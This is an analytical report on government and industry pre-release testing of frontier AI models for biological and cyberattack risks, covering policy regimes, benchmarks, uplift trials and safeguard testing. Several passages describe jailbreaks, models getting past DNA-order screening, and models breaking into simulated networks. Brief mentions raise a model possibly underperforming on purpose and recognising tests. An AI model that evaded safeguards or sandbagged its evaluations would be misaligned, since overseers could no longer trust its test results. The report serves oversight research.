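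*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A company that allowed only three days would also be within the framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered" using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming biology results but ordinary hacking skills would not qualify.

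The order also says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected in May, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August. The White House did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot check what happens when a model does badly.

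### What UK AISI gets from developers

UK AISI also tests by agreement and cannot block a release. Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that the institute would not get to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

OpenAI does not seem to have shut UK AISI out for long. On 1 December the institute published results from cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off. Both models were already on the market by then. The September reports also weaken the British government's argument that a legal duty would put its access at risk, because they suggest its access is insecure even without one.

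### How the US government took two models offline

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw models, without any law on testing. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to provide Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

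Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury secretary. The Commerce Department sent its letter within about a day. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's finding, and Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The legal basis was also doubtful. The department relied on export-control law, but when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

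Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with a standard process and a range of emergency remedies. The episode supports his proposal well, because such an agency could have reproduced the jailbreak, checked whether it worked on rival models and ordered a fix. The episode is weaker support for testing every frontier model before release, since an agency that could act quickly on new findings might have been enough.

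### China's assessment and filing

China already has a mandatory system. Carvao explains that under rules from 2023, providers of generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public, but not models that a company uses only internally. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

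The assessment is mostly about what a service will say. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a broadly similar national standard followed in 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including content that threatens state power, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. A provider must:

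- draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them;
- show that the service refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse;
- show that it refuses no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

The provider can run these tests itself or hire someone else, and officials can try the service before they accept the filing.

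The pass marks are more precise than anything in SB 53 or the EU Code of Practice. But they apply to a service with safeguards in place, and the listed risks do not specifically include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Heron's developer could add its filter and pass without any official learning that the underlying model had scored 57% on troubleshooting. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, goes further and recommends dangerous-capability evaluations and red teaming before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

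China's experience shows that a state can require checks on hundreds of services without halting its AI industry. It is weaker evidence of how long a serious test of dangerous capabilities would take. Carvao also warns that Chinese review mixes safety with industrial strategy and political control.

### What the American proposals would add

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already do classified weapons work. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

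As introduced, the bill would require developers to take part in testing, but a company that cooperated fully could still release its model after a terrible result. Officials would report what they learned to Congress and propose a permanent system of oversight, with nationalization among the options to consider. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would have companies test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It offers legislators several ways to stop unsafe models. An agency could act if a developer had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further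 models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Developers would not have to wait for permission before each release, so the framework is closer to a recall power than to a license. OpenAI's proposal is milder because its evaluator could not block deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out.

Microsoft wants Congress to set up graduated powers in advance. Officials could start by asking for more information, tests or safeguards, and go as far as restricting a company's access to computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that officials would gain by mid-2027 the power to stop a release, and that the plan would prohibit AI designed to defeat encryption.

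Some legislators would ban certain systems regardless of test results. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Officials enforcing a ban would still need tests to determine whether a system had a forbidden trait. If the traits were defined broadly, the ban might cover models that people already use.

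| | Who tests | Mandatory? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI agreements | Government | No | The developer |
| China's filing system | Provider, with official checks | Yes | The regulator |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Yes | The government, if the developer does not take part |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government body | Yes | An agency or court, after a listed violation |
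| Microsoft's plan | Developer, third parties and government | Yes | Officials, using graduated powers |

None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. Members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) points out that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published on 1 December, reported that Amodei's ideas had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Microsoft's announcement a week later suggests that the industry is a little more receptive than that.

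### Capture by the industry

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his support for regulation draws this accusation. Large developers can afford lawyers and long reviews, while a new competitor may not be able to. Officials who depend on the industry for expertise may also adopt the largest companies' view of safety.

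Anthropic's framework would limit the burden on small firms by covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt nearly every start-up, though not a well-funded newcomer with one expensive model.

Rasser replies differently, arguing that companies can capture the government even without an agency. In June, he says, the government acted on one company's unvalidated claims about another company's models. He is right that companies can influence the government even when it has no testing body. But this does not show that a new agency would resist their influence, and Microsoft wants industry expertise involved in putting the rules into practice from the start. The agency would need enough technical staff of its own to tell when the companies'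 advice was self-serving.

### How long a review would take

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that review before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Carvao also quotes Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, who accepts some review if it takes "a few days or a few weeks".

Even a one-month delay matters to developers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Its CEO, Amodei, called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 30-day review would last more than two-thirds as long as a six-week delay.

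The actual delay could be much shorter if officials worked alongside the company. If Heron's developer needs three weeks for its own final tests and the government starts a 30-day review the day those tests begin, the review adds nine days. A common requirement would also slow every American competitor, so none would gain by skipping it, though developers abroad who stayed out of the American market would not be slowed.

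Legislators could set a deadline after which a developer may proceed unless the agency objects. That would protect companies from slow reviews, but an understaffed agency might then let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time. A regulator can also set conditions instead of simply approving or refusing a release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a "release gate" at which regulators could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before they authorize a model. He compares advance approval of large training runs to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

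### Whether governments could do the work

Most governments could not run a pre-release testing system today. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed some classified capacity.

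The United States and Britain are better placed, since both have bodies that have tested frontier models for years. But CAISI has been able to choose its projects, whereas an agency with a legal duty to test would have to examine every covered model on time, defend its findings in court and compete with developers for staff. Microsoft replies that governments can build on the practices of industry and outside evaluators. Anthropic would begin with independent evaluators and let a government testing service supplement or replace them later. That order seems sensible, though it would delay much of the benefit of the government's secret knowledge.

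A weak test could also do harm if people treated it as proof of safety. A company whose model contributed to a disaster might argue that the government had approved it. Amodei argues that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Companies would then have a reason to find problems that the official tests missed.

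### Political misuse of a veto

A government that can block a model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. For example, an administration might threaten to delay a model because it objects to the model's answers to political questions, and call the delay a safety measure.

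Recent events make the worry realistic. In March, three months before the shutdown, Anthropic wanted to restrict some uses of its models, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. Rasser notes that some people would call the shutdown retaliation, although his own argument does not depend on that. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about the center's independence. (The administration has renamed the center CAISSI, for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

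Supporters of a veto reply that a statute could restrain officials more than current arrangements do. Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to go to court for any remedy, except that it could issue temporary orders in cases of imminent danger, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could get its decisions reviewed quickly. Under another of Anthropic's options, the agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

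This last safeguard conflicts with Microsoft's main reason for involving the government. If intelligence officials knew from secret sources that a model could defeat a particular defense, but the independent evaluator had found nothing, the agency could not act. Legislators could instead let the agency rely on classified evidence and have a judge with a security clearance review it in private. The developer might then have to contest a decision without seeing all the reasons for it, as Anthropic did in June, but a court could at least check that the reasons existed.

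## Whether published tests cover biological weapons risk

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that developers test for biological risk better than for any other. Anthropic observed in 2025 that every frontier developer's safety framework refers to this risk, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report on it when they release a major model. Critics reply that the tests fall short of what the law requires. SB 53 covers models that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, while a typical biology test measures whether a model can answer hard questions about laboratory work.

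How much this gap matters depends on how well a high score predicts what a malicious person could do in a laboratory. It also increasingly depends on safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic no longer try to show that their best models would be useless to a novice.

### The thresholds for biological weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic each set two thresholds, a lower one for helping novices with existing weapons and a higher one for helping experts with new ones. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. A High model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, as Fortune (2025) reported when OpenAI first applied the label to a product. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process on its own. Anthropic's equivalents are CB-1 and CB-2. For CB-2, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace the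 rare expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise need.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest revision, the company has added lower "tracked" levels so that it starts assessing and reducing a risk before a model reaches the critical level.

The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on a common biosafety threshold in 2025. Its members come closest to sharing a threshold at the lower level, where most ask whether a model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. They still have to decide how much help is significant. In 2025, Anthropic set figures for a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. It would expect significant extra risk if a model multiplied their scores by five, and very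 little if it multiplied them by less than 2.8.

### How developers came to assume the danger

Until 2025, developers usually released a model after concluding that it could not give a novice much help with biological weapons. Anthropic stopped relying on that argument in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In its planning trial, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's lower threshold, but not by enough to reassure the company. It released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons.

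OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated its High safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, called this a significant step. This precaution has since become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Google kept to the older approach for longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still judged that the model had not reached the company's critical level.

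When evidence is weak, it is sensible for a company to assume the worst, because a borderline result then cannot justify releasing a model without safeguards. But a company that does this has less reason to measure how much its model helps. If Heron's developer had decided in advance to add a filter, it could have skipped its uplift study, and nobody would know whether Heron helped novices slightly or a great deal. That difference is important under a law whose requirements depend on whether a risk is material.

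Anthropic now concentrates on the higher threshold, CB-2, and still argues that its models fall short of it, though that is getting harder to argue. In June 2026 it found the CB-2 judgement much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In September it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and expressed some uncertainty about CB-2. The newest automated test behind that conclusion seems to date from May, when Anthropic introduced a computational design task with Claude Opus 4.8.

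The current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's decision to offer Fable to everyone therefore relies much more on those safeguards than on any limit to what the model knows.

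### What the newest tests measure

Some of the most detailed public results for a current model come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. It tested several versions, including one without any biological safeguards.

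The simplest tests are knowledge benchmarks, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about virology and practical laboratory work. SecureBio uses it to compare models with PhD-level experts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost three times as high as the experts. SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer, so the score reflects what the model knows, not what an ordinary customer could get from it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test, but lower on a molecular biology test and a set of highly specialized questions.

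OpenAI also runs its own benchmarks. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life scientists, lists eight. Two require written answers about laboratory procedures and what went wrong with them, which makes guessing harder than in a multiple-choice test. For one of these two, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the same questions, and their median score was 42%. Anthropic has graded models on long, multi-step virology tasks and given them questions that combine text with images.

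OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for its High threshold from those for Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High tests and made a small net gain on the Critical tests. He doubts that the model deserves the Critical label but is not confident, partly because it might be underperforming on purpose.

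Agent tests give the model software and a goal, and leave it to work out the steps. In one, SecureBio asked the model to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers that describe them. In another, it measured whether the model could get around the screening that companies use to catch dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. The second test is closer to a real obstacle than any list of questions, because an attacker who cannot obtain materials may have little use for knowledge. The version without safeguards scored about 70% on it, which suggests that screening alone would not stop someone using a capable model. But the test uses screening software, and a real company may also check who its customer is.

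*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several exploratory tests that OpenAI added for GPT-6.2 Astra. One tests whether the model can predict how experiments will turn out, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another, by the company Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of work with harmless organisms in an advanced laboratory. The model has to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning score on this test, so even a very high score would not trigger any action.

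For expert red teaming, OpenAI invited two leading specialists in pandemic science to look for new threats using a version of the model without safeguards. They concluded that the model was weak at combining known ideas into novel scenarios. This is reassuring, but the specialists used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist at an early stage of planning, and the Critical threshold is partly about what an expert could achieve. An expert who spent weeks guiding the model might get much more out of it. OpenAI has good reason not to publish the details outsiders would need to judge this.

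| Test | Model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | GPT-6.2 Astra | Experts: 21.6% | About 61% |
| Rebuilding published biology tools | GPT-6.2 Astra, no safeguards | Published results | 77.9% to 106.6%, depending on the task |
| Getting past DNA-order screening | GPT-6.2 Astra, no safeguards | GPT-6 Astra: 72.8% | 69.8% |
| Proposing new threats | GPT-6.2 Astra, no safeguards | None | Weak, according to two experts |
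| Planning by people with the model | Claude Opus 4, no safeguards | Internet only: 25% | 63% |

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers biological risk, in about 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google assesses the model against its critical and tracked capability levels, uses additional question sets, and brings in independent testers. It also considers whether the model recognized that it was being tested or deliberately did badly.

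*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on Argon on 13 October. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a stronger model. When releases come this close together, a developer will be tempted to rely on comparing the new model with the earlier one instead of testing it in full.

### The laboratory trial of novices

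None of these tests has people do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial that did, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that together model the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose a flattering measure after seeing the results.

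Only 4 of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%) finished. The difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Smaller measures were more favorable to the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that participants who had models did better on 16 of 17 of them. The widest gap on a single task, 68.8% against 55.3%, narrowly missed significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their chance of success.

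So few people finished that the trial could have missed an important effect on the main measure. By a standard calculation, a study would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Even from that low base, a doubling would matter for a weapon that could kill thousands. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models don't let most beginners do this work, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

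The trial also ended more than a year before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so a participant using current models might not get the same help.

### Why the benchmarks and the trial disagree

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices with models did much worse in the trial than one would have predicted from that result.

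Studies done entirely on a computer do find large effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and Active Site's, calls the two the most rigorous attempts yet to assess this kind of risk empirically.

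Part of the explanation is that a benchmark question gives the model an accurate description of the failed experiment, including the details that matter. A novice in the lab has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details to mention, and then carry out the advice with little practice at lab work. One mistake can ruin a week's work even if the advice was good.

People also use models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices were either failing to get the models' best answers or ignoring them. More practice, or better questions from the model, would probably reduce this problem. The simulated laboratory test suggests a larger change, because a model that operates the instruments itself would depend much less on a novice's manual skill. However, few would-be attackers have an automated laboratory.

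Regulators should probably treat a benchmark score as a rough upper limit on the help a beginner would get from a model, and as a poor guide to the actual amount. A low score would still be reassuring, but the leading models no longer score low.

Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist who lacks one or two specialized skills is closer to making a weapon than any beginner, and could gain more from a model that supplies those skills. Active Site's result has little bearing on such a biologist. Developers do consider experts at the higher threshold, but their evidence there is mostly computational tasks and the opinions of small groups of specialists, with nothing comparable to a randomized trial of 153 people.

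### How developers and outsiders test the safeguards

Once a developer assumes that its model is dangerous without safeguards, the case for release depends on the safeguards working. Developers usually have at least two layers of safeguards, refusal training and separate classifiers that read a conversation and block it if it becomes dangerous. Google tests whether its safeguards cover the range of harmful requests. It separately tests how well they withstand jailbreaks, and rates the jailbreaks by severity.

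SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows why testers should examine each layer of safeguards separately. With the classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test, although previous models had refused all of them. In some cases it swapped a dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, which might still have taught the user something. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request.

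Ordinary customers would not have noticed the flaw, because every version with full safeguards refused the whole test. It would have mattered if someone had got past the classifiers, or if OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer. This is close to the best result voluntary testing can produce, since outsiders found a serious flaw, the company fixed it before release, and both facts became public. But OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, so a perfect score on that test is weaker evidence than a perfect score on a new one would be.

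Refusal tests also have to include harmless questions, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. SecureBio's BioTIER test mixes high-risk prompts with safe ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Anthropic had the opposite problem with Claude Fable 5, which handed many harmless biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced these handovers by about 85%. The change benefits doctors and students, but a developer that narrows a filter this much needs to check again that dangerous questions do not get through.

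Safeguards are hardest to test against persistent attackers, who can keep asking. In an earlier report on a set of OpenAI models, SecureBio said it had not systematically assessed how well the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks, so it could not say whether a highly motivated user would get around them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests, but he thinks this only partly solved the problem. In the on-screen study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards. Those models were older, but the participants were beginners with no special skill at jailbreaking.

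### Coverage at xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

Some other developers' published tests cover less. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in ordinary chat, even when testers used jailbreaks. xAI's own jailbreak test used prepared single-message prompts, which are easier to withstand than a long conversation with someone who adapts. xAI also gave an early version of the model to outside evaluators, who focused on catastrophic risks. These are useful tests of safeguards, but a refusal rate does not show how much help the model could give if the safeguards failed.

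Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons and defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026), an outside study, compared the general helpfulness of Meta's Muse Spark with that of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using 73 harmless science questions phrased as a novice might ask them. Such questions are safe to publish, so anyone can repeat the comparison, but they can show only indirectly how a model would help with a weapon.

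The Chinese developer DeepSeek published safety results with its paper on the R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. The results mostly concern harmful content and refusals. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and better with an external filter. But anyone can download R1, run it without the filter and train away the refusals. Capability tests matter most for such a model, because the developer cannot rely on safeguards after release. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also trains models, did test for biological and chemical risks in July 2025. It could not rule out that most of the models it examined had reached its warning level.

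### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Laws in California and Europe cover biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but developers publish much more about biological weapons than about the other three. OpenAI assesses biological and chemical risks together, yet all eight tests it lists under that heading for GPT-Rosalind-6 are about biology. The capability assessment in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers all four kinds of weapon, while the section on resistance to jailbreaks covers only chemical and biological harm.

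In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating nuclear and radiological risks as a main category and made them a subject for further research. Anthropic's thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear filter Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration classified questions with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. The agency's experts also tested Claude itself, but their findings remain largely secret.

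Developers can defend emphasizing biology over nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials that governments guard closely, so advice from a model removes less of the difficulty than it might in biology. That argument is weaker for chemical weapons, since a small group can obtain many of the ingredients. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A developer that mentions chemical weapons in its framework but publishes only biology results gives outsiders little basis for judging whether it has tested the chemical risk properly.

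### What would settle the question

The most useful next step would be to repeat Active Site's trial using current models without safeguards and several times as many participants, including both beginners and people with some training in biology. If participants with models still did no better than those without them, the critics would have to accept that benchmarks have greatly exaggerated the danger so far. If they did much better, developers would have been right to assume the danger, and supporters of voluntary testing would have to base their case on the strength of the safeguards alone.

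Researchers would also have to agree beforehand on what result counts as a material increase in risk. Existing studies differ in how they define a novice, what help they give the comparison group and how they score success, so their results are hard to combine.

Developers could not run such a trial before every release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and Active Site's trial took eight weeks of laboratory work before any analysis of the results. Developers could instead pay jointly for a large trial every year or so and use it to work out what their cheaper tests predict about laboratory performance. If people with a model that scored 60% on virology questions performed no better in the laboratory than people with one that scored 40%, regulators would know not to put much weight on the difference in scores.

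A trial of this kind would not test the safeguards. To test them, outside specialists would need several weeks to attack a finished model by any means a determined user might try, and permission to publish how long they took to get dangerous help. A figure such as "200 hours of expert work" would be much more informative than a refusal rate, and a developer could publish it without revealing how the attack worked.

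## Whether published tests cover cyberattack risk

Developers can test for cyberattack risk more directly than for biological risk, because a copy of a company's network works much like the real one and a model can break into it without hurting anyone. People disagree about what regulators can conclude from a successful break-in. Some think results on practice targets are a fair guide to what a released model would let attackers do. Others reply that practice targets lack the security staff who catch many real intruders, and that testers usually switch off the safeguards an ordinary customer would face.

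The disagreement became more pressing on 1 December 2026, when UK AISI reported that two models OpenAI had already released broke into AISI's hardest practice network in every run they completed.

### The thresholds that developers share

In its February 2026 guide, the Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds are mostly variations on two ideas. One is "non-expert uplift", meaning a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is autonomy, meaning a model can carry out a whole attack without human involvement.

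Companies define their thresholds for cyberattack risk differently. Meta asks whether a model could automatically take over a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice. Amazon asks whether a model would help a moderately skilled person, such as one with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Google DeepMind asks whether a model's help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale. A model that helped a student find flaws in a popular program might reach Amazon's threshold but fall well short of Meta's.

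The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that most frameworks do not discuss what state hackers could do with a model, although skilled and well-funded attackers may be able to cause the most harm. It also acknowledges that developers have no agreed definition of best security practice, so they cannot say precisely what counts as a well-protected target. The Forum recommends using several kinds of evidence together to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, because no single test is likely to settle the question.

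### From puzzles to flaws in real software

The quickest tests are short security puzzles, called capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must get past some protection to retrieve a hidden item. Computers can score them, so they are easy to repeat. But people publish solutions online, and a model's training data may include them. Each puzzle also has a clear objective, which a real attacker would have to work out alone.

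Puzzles used to separate models fairly well. On UK AISI's expert-level set, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%, according to gentic.news. Puzzles are less informative now. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of individual network-attack tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 94%. But on UK AISI's hardest network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, a much larger gap than a regulator would have expected from the individual-task scores alone.

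Developers also test whether a model can find flaws in real software and turn them into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which starts from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score could mean that the model had partly memorized the older flaws or that the newer ones were harder. While working on the new set, the model also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

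OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them. Because the targets were real products, this is strong evidence about capability, but it is weaker evidence about what the public could do with Astra. OpenAI's published benchmark results are for the version for vetted security users, not the default one.

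An exploit is also only one part of an attack. The attacker still has to choose a victim, reach the vulnerable system, move through the network and do damage before the defenders respond. Tests on simulated networks cover more of these steps.

### UK AISI's simulated networks

UK AISI tests models on simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges. The model receives a goal and has to plan the attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and includes an attack route that the institute deliberately left open. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

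According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview doubled that success rate. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Accounts differ on whether GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 or 3 of 10 attempts. The difference hardly matters, because with so few attempts a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. These results show that a model can complete the range but are a poor basis for ranking models.

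The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, with no help beyond being told that goal.

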